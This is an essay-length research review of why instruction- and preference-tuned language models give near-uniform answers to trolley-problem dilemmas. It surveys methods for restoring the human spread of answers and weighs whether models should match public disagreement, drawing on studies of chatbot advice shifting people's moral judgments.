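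In principle, instruction tuning need not narrow a model's answers. It uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining, which is lowest when the model matches the distribution of its examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning, the method behind instruction tuning, could raise or lower a model's diversity toward that of its training data. But if nearly all the example responses take the same side in a dilemma, a model that matches them will nearly always take that side too.

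### Rival explanations

#### One-sided texts

A model may have learned to give nearly uniform answers before any post-training. The web contains many discussions of the trolley problem, and if most of them endorse pulling the lever, a base model will mostly do the same. If a base model already pulls the lever in 95% of runs, preference tuning with raters who favor pulling 70/30 and $\beta = 1$ would raise this to 98%. If 80% of people pull the lever, the tuned model's distance from them would be 0.18, but the base model's distance was already 0.15.

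This explanation is more plausible for famous cases than for new ones. When the prompt described the case in full, GPT-4o always pulled the lever and never pushed the man, which also fits the explanation because these are the standard verdicts in the literature. Measuring the probabilities of GPT-4o's base model would test the explanation, but OpenAI hasn't released that model.

#### A taste for typical text

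Raters may also reward an answer for being familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports a finding by Zhang and colleagues that raters tend to favor responses to which base models assign higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

A slight taste of this kind could have a large effect. Suppose the starting model gives A 70% of the time. The raters have no moral preference between A and B, but 52% of them prefer A because they find it a little more natural. The difference in reward is then about 0.08. With $\beta = 0.1$, dividing by $\beta$ gives 0.8, and the tuned model answers A 84% of the time. This is almost the same result as in the first example, where $\beta = 1$ and 70% of raters preferred A. Answers could therefore become more uniform even if nobody involved thought one option was morally better.

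#### General loss of randomness

Post-trained models also tend to repeat one answer on questions unrelated to morality. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts for which each option should come up equally often, but more than 94% of calls gave the same option. On some prompts, the gap between the scores of the top options was over 14, which means odds of more than a million to one in favor of the top option. At temperature 2, the odds would still be about 1,100 to one.

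Its comparison of base and instruction-tuned models points to post-training as the cause, but doesn't separate preference tuning from the other stages. If a model can't vary its answer when nothing is at stake, its uniform trolley answers are poor evidence of strong moral conviction. Post-training can't fully explain uniform trolley answers, though, because some post-trained models vary theirs, as o3-mini did on the footbridge case.

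#### Refusal training

Developers also train models to decline harmful requests, and this might discourage some moral answers more than others. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) tested versions of two models after abliteration, an edit to a model's weights that suppresses its tendency to refuse. The study measured the ratio of the variance in each model's survey answers to the variance in people's answers. For gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.90, so safety training may have been narrowing its answers slightly. But for Google's Gemma 3, the ratio fell from 0.67 to 0.45.

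The results don't suggest that safety training narrows answers in general, though they cover only two models, and abliteration may damage other abilities along with refusals. In the same study, a random forest, a statistical method with no language model or safety training, had a ratio of 0.72. Some narrowing is therefore common in methods that predict survey answers from limited information, so a chatbot's training may not explain all of it.

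#### Reasoning training

Training on checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems, involves no raters with moral opinions, but it could still make a model more decisive in general. The gap Binz and colleagues found was slightly larger for reasoning models than for instruction-tuned ones. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that any training that maximizes expected reward pushes a model toward a single outcome.

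The final stage of OLMo 2's training was of this kind, and it changed the SimBench scores by less than two points at every size. Letting models reason longer before answering also made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8 without reasoning and 39.5 with it, while o4-mini gained about a point from more reasoning effort. But these scores measure how well models estimate public opinion. On the trolley problem itself, OpenAI's reasoning models gave nearly uniform answers to the lever case but divided answers to some versions of the footbridge case, so reasoning training doesn't have a consistent effect on spread.

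### The missing test on trolley cases

SimBench contains the switch, loop and footbridge cases from the Moral Machine website, with the share of people who chose each answer. Hu and colleagues don't report results on these cases separately for base and tuned models. In their regression across all models, which accounts for the model and for how much people disagreed, the models' estimates were closer to people's answers on these cases than on any of the other 19 datasets. This suggests that models can roughly predict how people divide on the trolley problem, but it doesn't show that their own answers divide the same way.

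The last study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder is the nearest thing to a matched test on moral dilemmas. The chat version of Llama 3.1 was biased toward inaction and toward answering "no", while the base version showed neither bias. This is good evidence that post-training can change moral answers. But the study measured bias, not spread, and it compared only the base and chat versions, so it can't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of other post-training steps.

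A direct test would measure the probability that models in a family like OLMo 2 assign to each answer in the switch and footbridge cases after every stage of training. The prompt would need a format that base models can answer. In Shapira and colleagues' games, base models assigned about 90% of their probability to valid choices when the prompt ended in a structured answer field, but less than 10% when it ended in plain text.

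The competing explanations predict different results. If one-sided texts are responsible, the base model's answers will already be nearly uniform. If developers' example responses are responsible, the spread will shrink during instruction tuning. If the model is still divided after instruction tuning and the spread shrinks during preference tuning, preference tuning is the likelier cause. The published comparisons between reward models and raters suggest also using the reward model to score "pull" and "don't pull". Dividing the difference between the scores by $\beta$ would predict how far the odds should move, and this prediction could be checked against the tuned model's probabilities.

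## Can prompting or training restore the human spread?

A model can reflect human disagreement in two ways. It can vary its own answers, for instance by pulling the lever in 80% of runs, or it can state that about 80% of people would pull it. Several models are much better at the second, and changing the prompt is enough to get the estimate. But a good estimate of public opinion doesn't change the model's own answers when someone asks whether to pull the lever. To change those answers, a developer has to vary the prompt between runs, add software that picks an answer at random, or train the model further. Researchers have tested few of these methods on sacrificial dilemmas.

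### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, demonstrated the difference with a biased coin. They told a model the coin's probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it gave to "H" and "T" were far from those in the prompt. The results were much closer when the model wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the probabilities.

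They then had five models estimate how particular groups had answered opinion surveys and how likely those groups were to read certain books. The table gives the average total variation distance between the estimates and the real answers for two of the models.

| | States percentages | Writes 30 sample answers | Next-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

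GPT-4's stated percentages did better than an equal split between the options, which would have scored 0.36, but its next-token probabilities did worse. Part of the difference between the first two columns is sampling error, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would have a distance of about 0.12 from it. The task was also easier than answering without examples, because some of the prompts included real results for five similar questions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses stated percentages because of this study, so its choice of method isn't independent support for them.

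### Five ways to ask about 144 moral scenarios

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to moral judgments in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*. They asked 727 Americans, representative of the country in ethnicity, gender and age, to rate 144 scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Half of the scenarios came from earlier research, and half were new versions that changed both the wording and the meaning.

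Four models then produced a distribution over the nine ratings for each scenario, by five methods:

- Repeated sampling: the model rates the scenario 500 times at temperature 1.
- Proportions: the model states what share of people would choose each rating.
- Mean and standard deviation: the model estimates both for a human sample, and software turns them into a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale.
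- Expanded: the model also estimates how lopsided the curve is, how heavy its tails are and whether it has two peaks.
- Hybrid: the average of the proportions and the bell curve.

| Distance from people | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Proportions | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
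| Expanded | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Hybrid | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Repeated sampling did worst for every model. The distances are larger with nine options than they would be for a yes-or-no question. Merging the nine ratings into "moral" and "immoral" could lower the distances but never raise them, because some of the errors within each side would cancel out. On the nine-point scale, a model that always gave the same rating would have a distance of 0.61 if 39% of people chose that rating.

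The best method depended on the model. GPT-5 did well when asked for proportions, but Qwen gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, even with a second attempt. On those 81, Qwen's proportions were slightly closer to the human distribution than repeated sampling was by total variation distance, but farther from it by earth mover's distance, which also counts how far along the scale answers are misplaced. Asking Qwen for a mean and standard deviation worked on 132 scenarios and came closer to the human distribution.

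The comparison is flawed because the repeated-sampling prompt asked for the model's own rating, while the other prompts asked about a sample of people. A model could accurately predict how people rate an act and still give a different rating as its own, so some of the improvement may come from changing the question rather than the form of the answer.

A second dataset mostly removes this problem. Dillion and colleagues used 36 questions on family values from a survey in 32 countries, and this time the repeated-sampling prompt told the model to answer as one randomly chosen participant. For the pooled international sample, GPT-4.1's distance was 0.52 with repeated sampling and 0.13 with stated proportions. Llama 3.3 70B's was 0.55 and 0.24. Evidently, the models matched the public's spread of answers much more closely when they estimated it directly than when they answered as random participants.

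Giving Llama the demographic details of real participants brought its distance down to 0.37, better than repeated sampling but worse than stated proportions. At the level of individuals it did poorly. The correlation between Llama's answers and those of the person described was 0.28, which accounts for only about 8% of the variation. (Binz and colleagues likewise found that such descriptions barely improve predictions of individual behavior.)

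The models could also partly predict which scenarios divide people. Across the 144 moral scenarios, the predicted standard deviations correlated with those of the human ratings at 0.53 for GPT-5 and 0.32 for GPT-3.5. It's hard to tell how much of the improvement depends on this ability, because almost any reasonable spread would improve on 500 nearly identical answers. A useful control would keep each model's estimate of the mean but assume the same standard deviation for every scenario.

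A model's confidence is not a reliable sign of a good estimate either. When GPT-5 was more confident in its own rating, its stated proportions tended to be closer to people's. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite relationship, and GPT-4o-mini showed none.

### How far the scenarios resemble trolley cases

These results don't extend very far to trolley judgments. The original scenarios came from a collection in which most scenarios describe one person doing one thing, such as lashing a pony or telling a shopkeeper that she gave too much change. People usually agree on whether such an act is good or bad and differ over how good or bad it is, whereas in the footbridge case they differ over whether to push the man.

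The bell-curve method can't produce two peaks. Suppose half of people rate pushing the man at −3 and half at 3. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 3. A bell curve with those values spreads people over the whole scale and puts only about a fifth of them at −3 or 3, so its distance from the human distribution is about 0.8 even though the mean and standard deviation are exactly right. The curve would still put half of people on each side, which is enough for a yes-or-no question.

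For such a question, a model only has to state one percentage. SimBench is still the best evidence that models can do this for trolley cases. Their estimates were closer to people's answers on the Moral Machine's trolley questions than on any of its other datasets. But those questions are well known and their results are published, so a model may be remembering the results.

Once a model can estimate the percentage of people who would pull the lever, software could easily reproduce the spread for each dilemma by drawing a random number and answering "pull" or "don't pull" accordingly. Meister and colleagues mention this possibility. The shares would be as accurate as the model's estimates, but separate draws for each dilemma would produce unrealistic combinations of answers. If 81% pull the lever and 51% push the man, independent draws would produce about 10% who push the man but refuse to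 pull the lever. That combination is probably rare among people.

### The dispute over reworded scenarios

To estimate a spread correctly, a model must also notice what a scenario says. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argued in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that models often fail to do this. They took 30 scenarios from the same collection and changed a few words in each so that the meaning changed a lot. In one, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". A total of 374 people took part, with different participants rating each version.

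People's average rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all 30 pairs, people's average ratings shifted by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The correlation between models and people was at least 0.97 on the original wordings and about 0.5 to 0.6 on the new ones. Schröder and colleagues concluded that models respond more to a text's similarity to texts they have seen than to its meaning.

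Dillion and colleagues replied that many of the new scenarios were nonsense. In one, somebody "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". New participants found these scenarios more confusing than the others, and their ratings of them varied more. The models' error was 1.08 points larger on the reworded scenarios than on the originals. This gap fell to 0.63 after adjusting for confusion, and to 0.44 after also adjusting for how much people's ratings varied, at which point it was no longer statistically significant. Dillion and colleagues also reworded the scenarios themselves. People found these versions clearer, and the four models' correlations with average human ratings on them were between 0.89 and 0.95.

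The reply's point about the kitten is convincing, and the high correlations on coherent rewordings are good evidence that models can follow a change of meaning. The statistical adjustment is less convincing because, with 30 pairs, the confidence interval around 0.44 runs from −0.21 to 1.08. The data are therefore compatible with no gap or with one as large as the original.

Some of the failures were also on clear scenarios. When a campaign to release "wrongfully convicted prisoners" became one to release "rightfully convicted prisoners", people's average rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81. In Schröder and colleagues' data, people disagreed more about this reworded scenario than about any other. Adjusting for disagreement therefore discounts a model's errors in the cases where failing to reproduce the human spread would matter most. Dillion and colleagues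 acknowledge that variability in the ratings can reflect real disagreement as well as confusion.

The models in the original study are old, and GPT-5 did well on the clearer rewordings. The dispute is also about average ratings, which a model can get right while getting the spread wrong. But a model that misreads a scenario is unlikely to estimate the spread well.

### Profiles made from human values

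Dynamic Moral Profiling is the prompting method that Russo and colleagues built to make models' verdicts on Reddit dilemmas vary as commenters' verdicts do. It resembles persona prompting, but it varies what the imagined person cares about instead of their age or gender. It works as follows:

1. The researchers count how often each of their 60 types of value, such as honesty or autonomy, appears in commenters' reasons.
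2. They form a separate set of frequencies for each topic. They draw these from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1. A setting called the concentration parameter keeps the topic's frequencies fairly close to the overall ones.
3. If a dilemma has 32 human judgments, they draw 32 value profiles from its topic's frequencies. A profile might contain three values, each with a weight.
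4. They put one profile into each prompt and ask the model for a verdict and a reason based on it.
5. They count the verdicts.

With this method, the average gap between models' and people's shares fell from 22 percentage points for the panel of ten models to 8, which Russo and colleagues report as a 64.3% improvement. On dilemmas where people disagreed most, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. The models' reasons also became more varied, with the ten most common values making up 51.3% of mentions instead of 81.6%.

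The method depends on human data, because the frequencies come from the same comments as the verdicts the model is meant to match. The researchers say they used all the reasons in the dataset, including those about the dilemmas they tested. Direct leakage is probably small, because a typical dilemma supplies only 32 of the 51,776 judgments, and knowing that commenters on family disputes often mention respect doesn't reveal how they voted on a particular one. But the model had a detailed record of one community's values, so the result is weaker evidence about communities that nobody has surveyed.

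The size of the improvement is also hard to believe. Sampling error alone would produce a gap of about 10 points near an even split and about 8 on average. The reported gap is no larger than that overall, and it is smaller where people were most divided. A few values typical of a topic shouldn't be enough to match people that closely. If the researchers pooled the verdicts from many dilemmas before comparing the shares, errors in opposite directions would have canceled out, which could explain such low figures. The results give good reason to think that value profiles help, but 64.3% may be a poor estimate of how much.

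A control experiment suggests that the choice of values matters. The researchers also built profiles from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, such as care and loyalty, and these did no better than the earlier methods.

Applying the method to trolley cases would require people's reasons for their answers. These reasons may be less useful than Reddit comments, since most of Hauser and colleagues' respondents could not justify both of their judgments. If people's stated values don't explain why they pull the lever but won't push the man, profiles made from those values may not reproduce the difference.

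### Why a higher temperature is not enough

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to make a model's answers vary, since they vary least at temperature 0. All ten models that Russo and colleagues tested came closer to people at temperature 1 than at 0, by 0.03 to 0.12. Sampling at temperature 1 only restores the spread already in the model's own probabilities, and going above 1 adds randomness unrelated to how people divide.

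A model might pull the lever with probability 99% and push the man with probability 1%, whereas 81% of Moral Machine respondents pulled and 51% pushed. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises the model's odds to the power $1/T$, so its shares change as follows.

| Temperature | Pulls the lever | Pushes the man | Average distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 0.34 |
| 3.2 | 81% | 19% | 0.16 |
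| 10 | 61% | 39% | 0.16 |
| Unlimited | 50% | 50% | 0.16 |

At a temperature of about 3.2, the model matches people on the switch case but is 32 points away on the footbridge case. Higher temperatures improve the footbridge match and worsen the switch match by the same amount, so on average they do no better than a coin toss. No temperature can take the model past 50% on the footbridge case, because temperature never changes which answer is more probable. A separate temperature for each dilemma would allow a better match, but choosing them requires knowing how people divide on each dilemma.

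Flattening a model's probabilities helps if the model ranks the options correctly but gives the first too much probability. When Meister and colleagues flattened GPT-4's probabilities, its distance fell from 0.55 to 0.27, well below the 0.36 of an equal split. Llama 3 70B's fell only from 0.50 to 0.47. Random dropout, which Kwon and colleagues tried, has a similar limitation because switching off connections at random adds no information about who disagrees.

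### Training on shares or on majorities

Prompting leaves the model's probabilities for the plain question as they were. Training can change them, and the choice of labels decides in which direction. Suppose that a share $p$ of people would act in some dilemma and that the model acts with probability $q$. If a developer trains the model on people's individual answers, using the same penalty as in pretraining, the average penalty is the cross-entropy

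$$L(q) = -p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The penalty's derivative is $-p/q + (1-p)/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q = p$, so the penalty is lowest when the model acts exactly as often as people do. Training directly on the shares gives the same formula.

Now suppose the developer first reduces each dilemma to its majority answer, as is common when preparing data for a classifier. If most people act, the label is always "act" and the penalty is $-\ln q$, which falls until $q$ reaches 1. The table compares the two penalties for a dilemma in which 80% of people act.

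| Model acts in | Penalty on people's answers | Penalty on the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of runs | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% of runs | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 99% of runs | 0.93 | 0.01 |

A model that chooses to act 99% of the time scores worse than one that chooses at random when it is compared with people's individual answers, but almost perfectly when it is compared with majority labels. Training on the same survey can therefore lead a model to reproduce disagreement or to ignore it, depending on whether individual answers are replaced with the majority label, which may look like routine data cleaning.

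The formula shows where the penalty is lowest on the training dilemmas but guarantees nothing about new ones. If each dilemma has only one or two human answers, a large model may memorize them and become overconfident. A model trained only on the switch case could learn to say "pull" 80% of the time and apply the same 80% to the footbridge case. To avoid this, the training data would need many dilemmas that split people in different proportions.

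### A penalty that preserves raters' preferences

Cross-entropy suits data in which people answer the question themselves. Preference tuning uses comparisons between responses, and its standard objective can turn a 70/30 split among raters into near unanimity. Xiao and colleagues asked what would have to replace the usual penalty for the tuned model to reproduce the raters' split. They found that, apart from terms that don't affect the solution, only one replacement works, which is a bonus equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to its response. They call it preference-matching regularization. With two answers, the objective becomes

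$$J(q) = q\,r_A + (1-q)\,r_B - q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

The last two terms are the entropy of the model's answers, so the model gains something by varying them. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^{r_A - r_B}$$

The right-hand side is the raters' odds of preferring A under the Bradley–Terry model. If 70% of raters prefer A, the tuned model answers A 70% of the time, compared with 84% or over 99.9% in the earlier examples with the standard penalty. The starting model's odds no longer appear in the formula, so any lopsidedness in them doesn't affect the result. This works only if the bonus has a weight of exactly 1. With a weight of 0.1, the model would again answer A more than 99.9% of the time.

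However, the bonus rewards variety among all possible strings of text, most of which are gibberish. When Xiao and colleagues applied it directly to OPT-1.3B, the output's perplexity was over 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard tuning. (Perplexity measures how improbable each token is on average, and fluent text scores low.) They therefore restricted the matching to responses that read like natural language and heavily penalized everything else.

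This version brought the tuned models closer to the reward model's preferences than standard tuning did. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reward model was 29% lower for Llama-2-7B and 41% lower for OPT-1.3B. These figures don't show whether the models' moral answers came to match people's, or even whether the reward model captured the raters' preferences accurately.

The method also has a problem with trolley answers because it matches preferences between whole responses. Suppose a model can produce three good responses that recommend pulling the lever and one good response that recommends against it, and raters like all four equally. A model that matches their preferences will give each response 25% of the time, so it will recommend pulling the lever in 75% of runs even though the raters have no preference. This problem disappears if the answers are single letters.

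### Learning from groups and from experiments

Group distributional preference optimization, a method from Yao and colleagues, handles disagreement by training a model to learn how common each belief is within a group and, separately, which responses people with a given belief prefer. To answer, the model selects a belief with probability proportional to its frequency, then responds based on that belief. In a trolley case, one belief might be that nobody may use a person as a mere means. If the model kept the same belief from one dilemma to the next, its answers could be more coherent than if it chose each one independently at random. Yao and colleagues tested the method on synthetic opinions and movie reviews, so its effect on moral dilemmas is unknown.

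Spectrum Tuning, which Sorensen and colleagues introduced in 2025, is closer to ordinary training on human answers. They assembled a large collection of tasks with many valid outputs, including varied human preferences and random numbers, and trained models to predict outputs drawn from each. The aim is to teach models to fit whatever distribution the prompt describes. An average improvement across so many kinds of task would be little evidence of improvement on the switch or footbridge cases.

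Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. It beat its base model in tests by Binz and colleagues. The average improvement on new tasks was 0.28 (Cohen's d), larger than the average loss of 0.11 from instruction tuning.

Centaur is also the only one of these four training methods that the studies discussed here tested on moral scenarios. On Schröder and colleagues' reworded scenarios, its correlation with people's average ratings was 0.61, compared with 0.64 for the Llama model it came from, so training on human choices in general did not make it better at judging unfamiliar moral scenarios. However, some of those scenarios were confusing, and the test compared only averages, so Centaur might still reproduce the spread of answers better than Llama does.

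Newer results suggest a trade-off between predicting individuals and reproducing how much people differ. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on predicting people's behavior. General-purpose models tended to get the average right but underestimate the differences between people. Models trained on behavioral data preserved more of those differences but were often worse at predicting individuals. Fine-tuning on a wider range of behavioral data improved both, so the trade-off may be avoidable. The human data came from economic games and a personality questionnaire and included no trolley problems.

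## Should a model match the spread of human answers?

Whether a model should match the spread of human answers depends on what it is used for. A researcher who uses a model in place of survey participants needs it to answer "pull the lever" about as often as people do. Someone who asks a model what to do sees only one answer, and it doesn't help them that another run would have given a different one. Some arguments for matching the human spread also support other approaches, such as telling users that people disagree.

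### Three kinds of pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) criticize developers for usually fitting models to the average human preference and treating disagreement as noise. They define three ways a model could represent a range of values instead.

A model is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 17% of that population approve of pushing the man off the footbridge, the model gives that answer in 17% of runs. Sampling the model repeatedly tests for this match.

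A model has Overton pluralism if it presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of views the public finds acceptable. Such a model's answers to the footbridge case would vary little between runs. Each time, it would explain that some people refuse to use a man's body as a means, while others think five deaths are worse than one. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to answer in this way.

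A model is steerably pluralistic if it faithfully answers from a perspective it is given. Such a model would say not to push the man when told to reason as a Kantian, and to push him when told to reason as a utilitarian. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a moral theory may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma, while a population usually allows several. For example, Brazilians disagree with one another, so a model asked what a Brazilian would do could faithfully give different answers.

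A model can meet one of these three definitions and fail another. If it always sets out both sides of the footbridge case and never gives a verdict, a yes-or-no survey will record only refusals. If refusals count as a separate answer, the model's distance from people would be 1, the worst possible score. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions, and they recommend different ones for different uses.

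### What happens to minorities

A developer who trains a model only on the majority's answer gives the minority no weight, whether it makes up 49% of the population or 1%. Matching the spread of human answers would at least let the minority's answer appear as often as people give it.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) showed in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that averaging people's preferences gives minorities less than their share. They examined a proposal by Noothigattu and colleagues for self-driving cars. Software would use each person's Moral Machine answers to estimate how much weight that person gives to each attribute, such as the victims' ages. It would then average the weights over the population, and the car would choose the outcome that scored highest under those averages.

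Feffer and colleagues imagine a population with a majority and a minority, and suppose that everyone within a group has the same weights. We can picture each group's weights as an arrow. The wider the angle $\varphi$ between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree. If the minority is a share $\alpha$ of the population and everyone reports honestly, the averaged arrow lies at an angle $\psi$ from the majority's, where

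$$\tan\psi = \frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha\cos\varphi}$$

The minority gets its way in a fraction $\psi/\varphi$ of the disputed cases, and this fraction shrinks as the minority differs more from the majority. A minority of 20% gets its way in 19.6% of disputed cases when $\varphi$ is 30 degrees, 15.6% when it is 90 degrees and 6% when it is 150 degrees.

Groups could also misreport their weights to gain influence. Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever neither group could do better by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute.

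These results are about a rule for making decisions, not a chatbot's answers. But preference tuning also merges many raters' preferences into one reward, so it is reasonable to worry that minorities lose influence there too. That worry alone doesn't show that the remedy is to give their view a share of the model's answers.

### Does advice change people's answers?

Another argument for matching is that if millions of people ask a model about the same dilemma and always get the same answer, their own answers may become more alike. Himmelreich worries about this in the lever case, where models recommended the sacrifice on many prompts and users may be inclined to defer to them. Pfeffer and colleagues suggest there could be a feedback loop in which a model picks up people's moral leanings and reinforces them through its advice.

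Both worries depend on a model's advice changing what people think. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Americans read an answer from ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Some thought it came from a human "moral advisor". The participants then judged either the switch or the footbridge case. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) repeated the footbridge part with 1,269 people in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* and removed the supporting argument from some answers. The table gives the percentage who thought it right to push the man.

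| Experiment and supposed adviser | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022, moral adviser | 72% | 17% |
| December 2022, ChatGPT | 63% | 25% |
| May 2023, moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| May 2023, ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| May 2023, moral adviser, no argument | 78% | 19% |
| May 2023, ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |

The advice determined which side had the majority, and removing the argument from the advice made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues think people accept advice on a dilemma because it gives them an easy way to avoid an unpleasant choice. In the 2022 experiment, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Many of them must have been wrong, because the judgments they said they would have made also differed with the advice they had read.

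The effect on ordinary users is probably smaller. The 2022 analysis kept only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could say afterward who had advised them and what the advice was, and people who ignored the advice would have been more likely to fail that check. Neither experiment reported a group that got no advice, so we can't tell how much each recommendation changed people's answers.

A single piece of advice may not change anyone's general outlook. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets with AI advisers, left open whether people adopt an adviser's moral orientation after advice on many dilemmas. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one built to argue from moral rules and the other from consequences. They used process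 dissociation to measure aversion to harm separately from concern for outcomes.

The rule-based version raised people's aversion to harm by 0.83, and the consequence-based version raised their concern for outcomes by 0.84. Both shifts were about as large as the initial standard deviation between people. Two weeks later, shifts of 0.60 and 0.68 remained. Participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some of this persistence could come from remembering their earlier answers.

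In a second experiment, 274 Americans also rated 11 proposed policies, such as mandatory vaccination and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues found that talking to the rule-based version increased aversion to harm, which was associated with less willingness to vote for any of the policies. The consequence-based version had no comparable effect. Since people rated the policies right after the discussions, the experiment doesn't show whether this influence lasts.

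These experiments are good evidence that a model can shift moral opinion, but a shift doesn't necessarily make people's opinions more alike. People who talked to the consequence-based version moved in the same direction, yet the standard deviation of their concern for outcomes rose from 0.78 before the discussions to 1.05 two weeks after them. On a yes-or-no question, the effect on spread also depends on how many people already agree with the advice. Advice to sacrifice one person for five would make people more unanimous about pulling the lever, which most already do, but would at first leave them more divided about pushing the man where only a minority accepts it.

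A model can make people's moral judgments more alike if someone designs it to. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults to rate everyday wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. High ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 on average, and low ones rose from 3.19 to 4.44. Both changes lasted at least two weeks. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out the tendency of extreme ratings to move toward the middle on a retest as the explanation. They also conclude that participants didn't notice the persuasion, but their only evidence is that people found this chatbot as likable and convincing as a neutral one.

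### Popular answers can be wrong

If it is wrong to push the man, a model that recommends pushing him in 51% of runs gives bad advice about half the time, no matter how many people agree. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributionally pluralistic model would give harmful answers as often as people do, and they suggest limiting it to reasonable answers. But someone would then have to decide which answers are reasonable, and matching the public was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid such decisions.

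A defender of matching can reply that reproducing the spread of human answers doesn't assume the popular ones are right. Having a model always give the majority answer depends on popularity even more, since a lead of one percentage point then decides every response. And where people still disagree after decades of argument, as philosophers do about the footbridge case, a developer has little basis for making a model certain.

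I find this a convincing argument against certainty, but not for matching the spread of human answers. Someone who is 60% confident that pushing is wrong says that they lean against it but aren't sure, rather than telling 40% of the people who ask that they should push. There is also no reason the right degree of confidence should equal the share of a website's visitors who chose one of two pictures.

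### Some of the spread is noise

Part of the spread in human answers comes from people who would answer differently if asked again next week. A model that matches the raw percentages for each answer reproduces this inconsistency as well as the differences between people's settled views.

One answer to this is to correct the target. Suppose that everyone has a settled view but departs from it on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of occasions. If a share $s$ of people have the settled view that one should push, the share $p$ who say so in a survey is

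$$p = s(1-\varepsilon) + (1-s)\varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{p-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest, 10% of footbridge ratings crossed the midpoint, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 5%. Correcting for this noise would lower a survey figure of 17% to 13% and one of 11% to 6%, and would leave 51% almost unchanged. These adjustments are small compared with the 40-point difference between the surveys, so noise is not a strong reason to give up on matching the human spread.

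The corrected figure depends on who is inconsistent. The same retest rate could arise if 80% of people had firm views and 20% tossed a coin. In that case, a survey in which 17% chose to push would include 7% who always would, 73% who never would, and 20% with no settled view, half of whom chose to push. A model could represent the undecided group only by sometimes saying that it can't decide, an answer most trolley surveys don't allow. Some people also change their minds for good reasons, so a correction that treats every change as a mistake would discard real moral opinions.

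### Whose answers count?

Matching the spread of human answers requires choosing whose answers to match. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) asks whether they should come from users worldwide, local communities, experts or historically marginalized groups. It warns that a distribution can seem neutral while hiding the social processes that produced it.

Whether the footbridge case has one correct answer or two reasonable ones could depend on whose judgments are used. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it, and as reasonable if a significant part of the population would. Hauser and colleagues' respondents rejected the push by 89 to 11, so "don't push" might well count as correct. The Moral Machine's visitors divided almost evenly, so for them both answers are reasonable.

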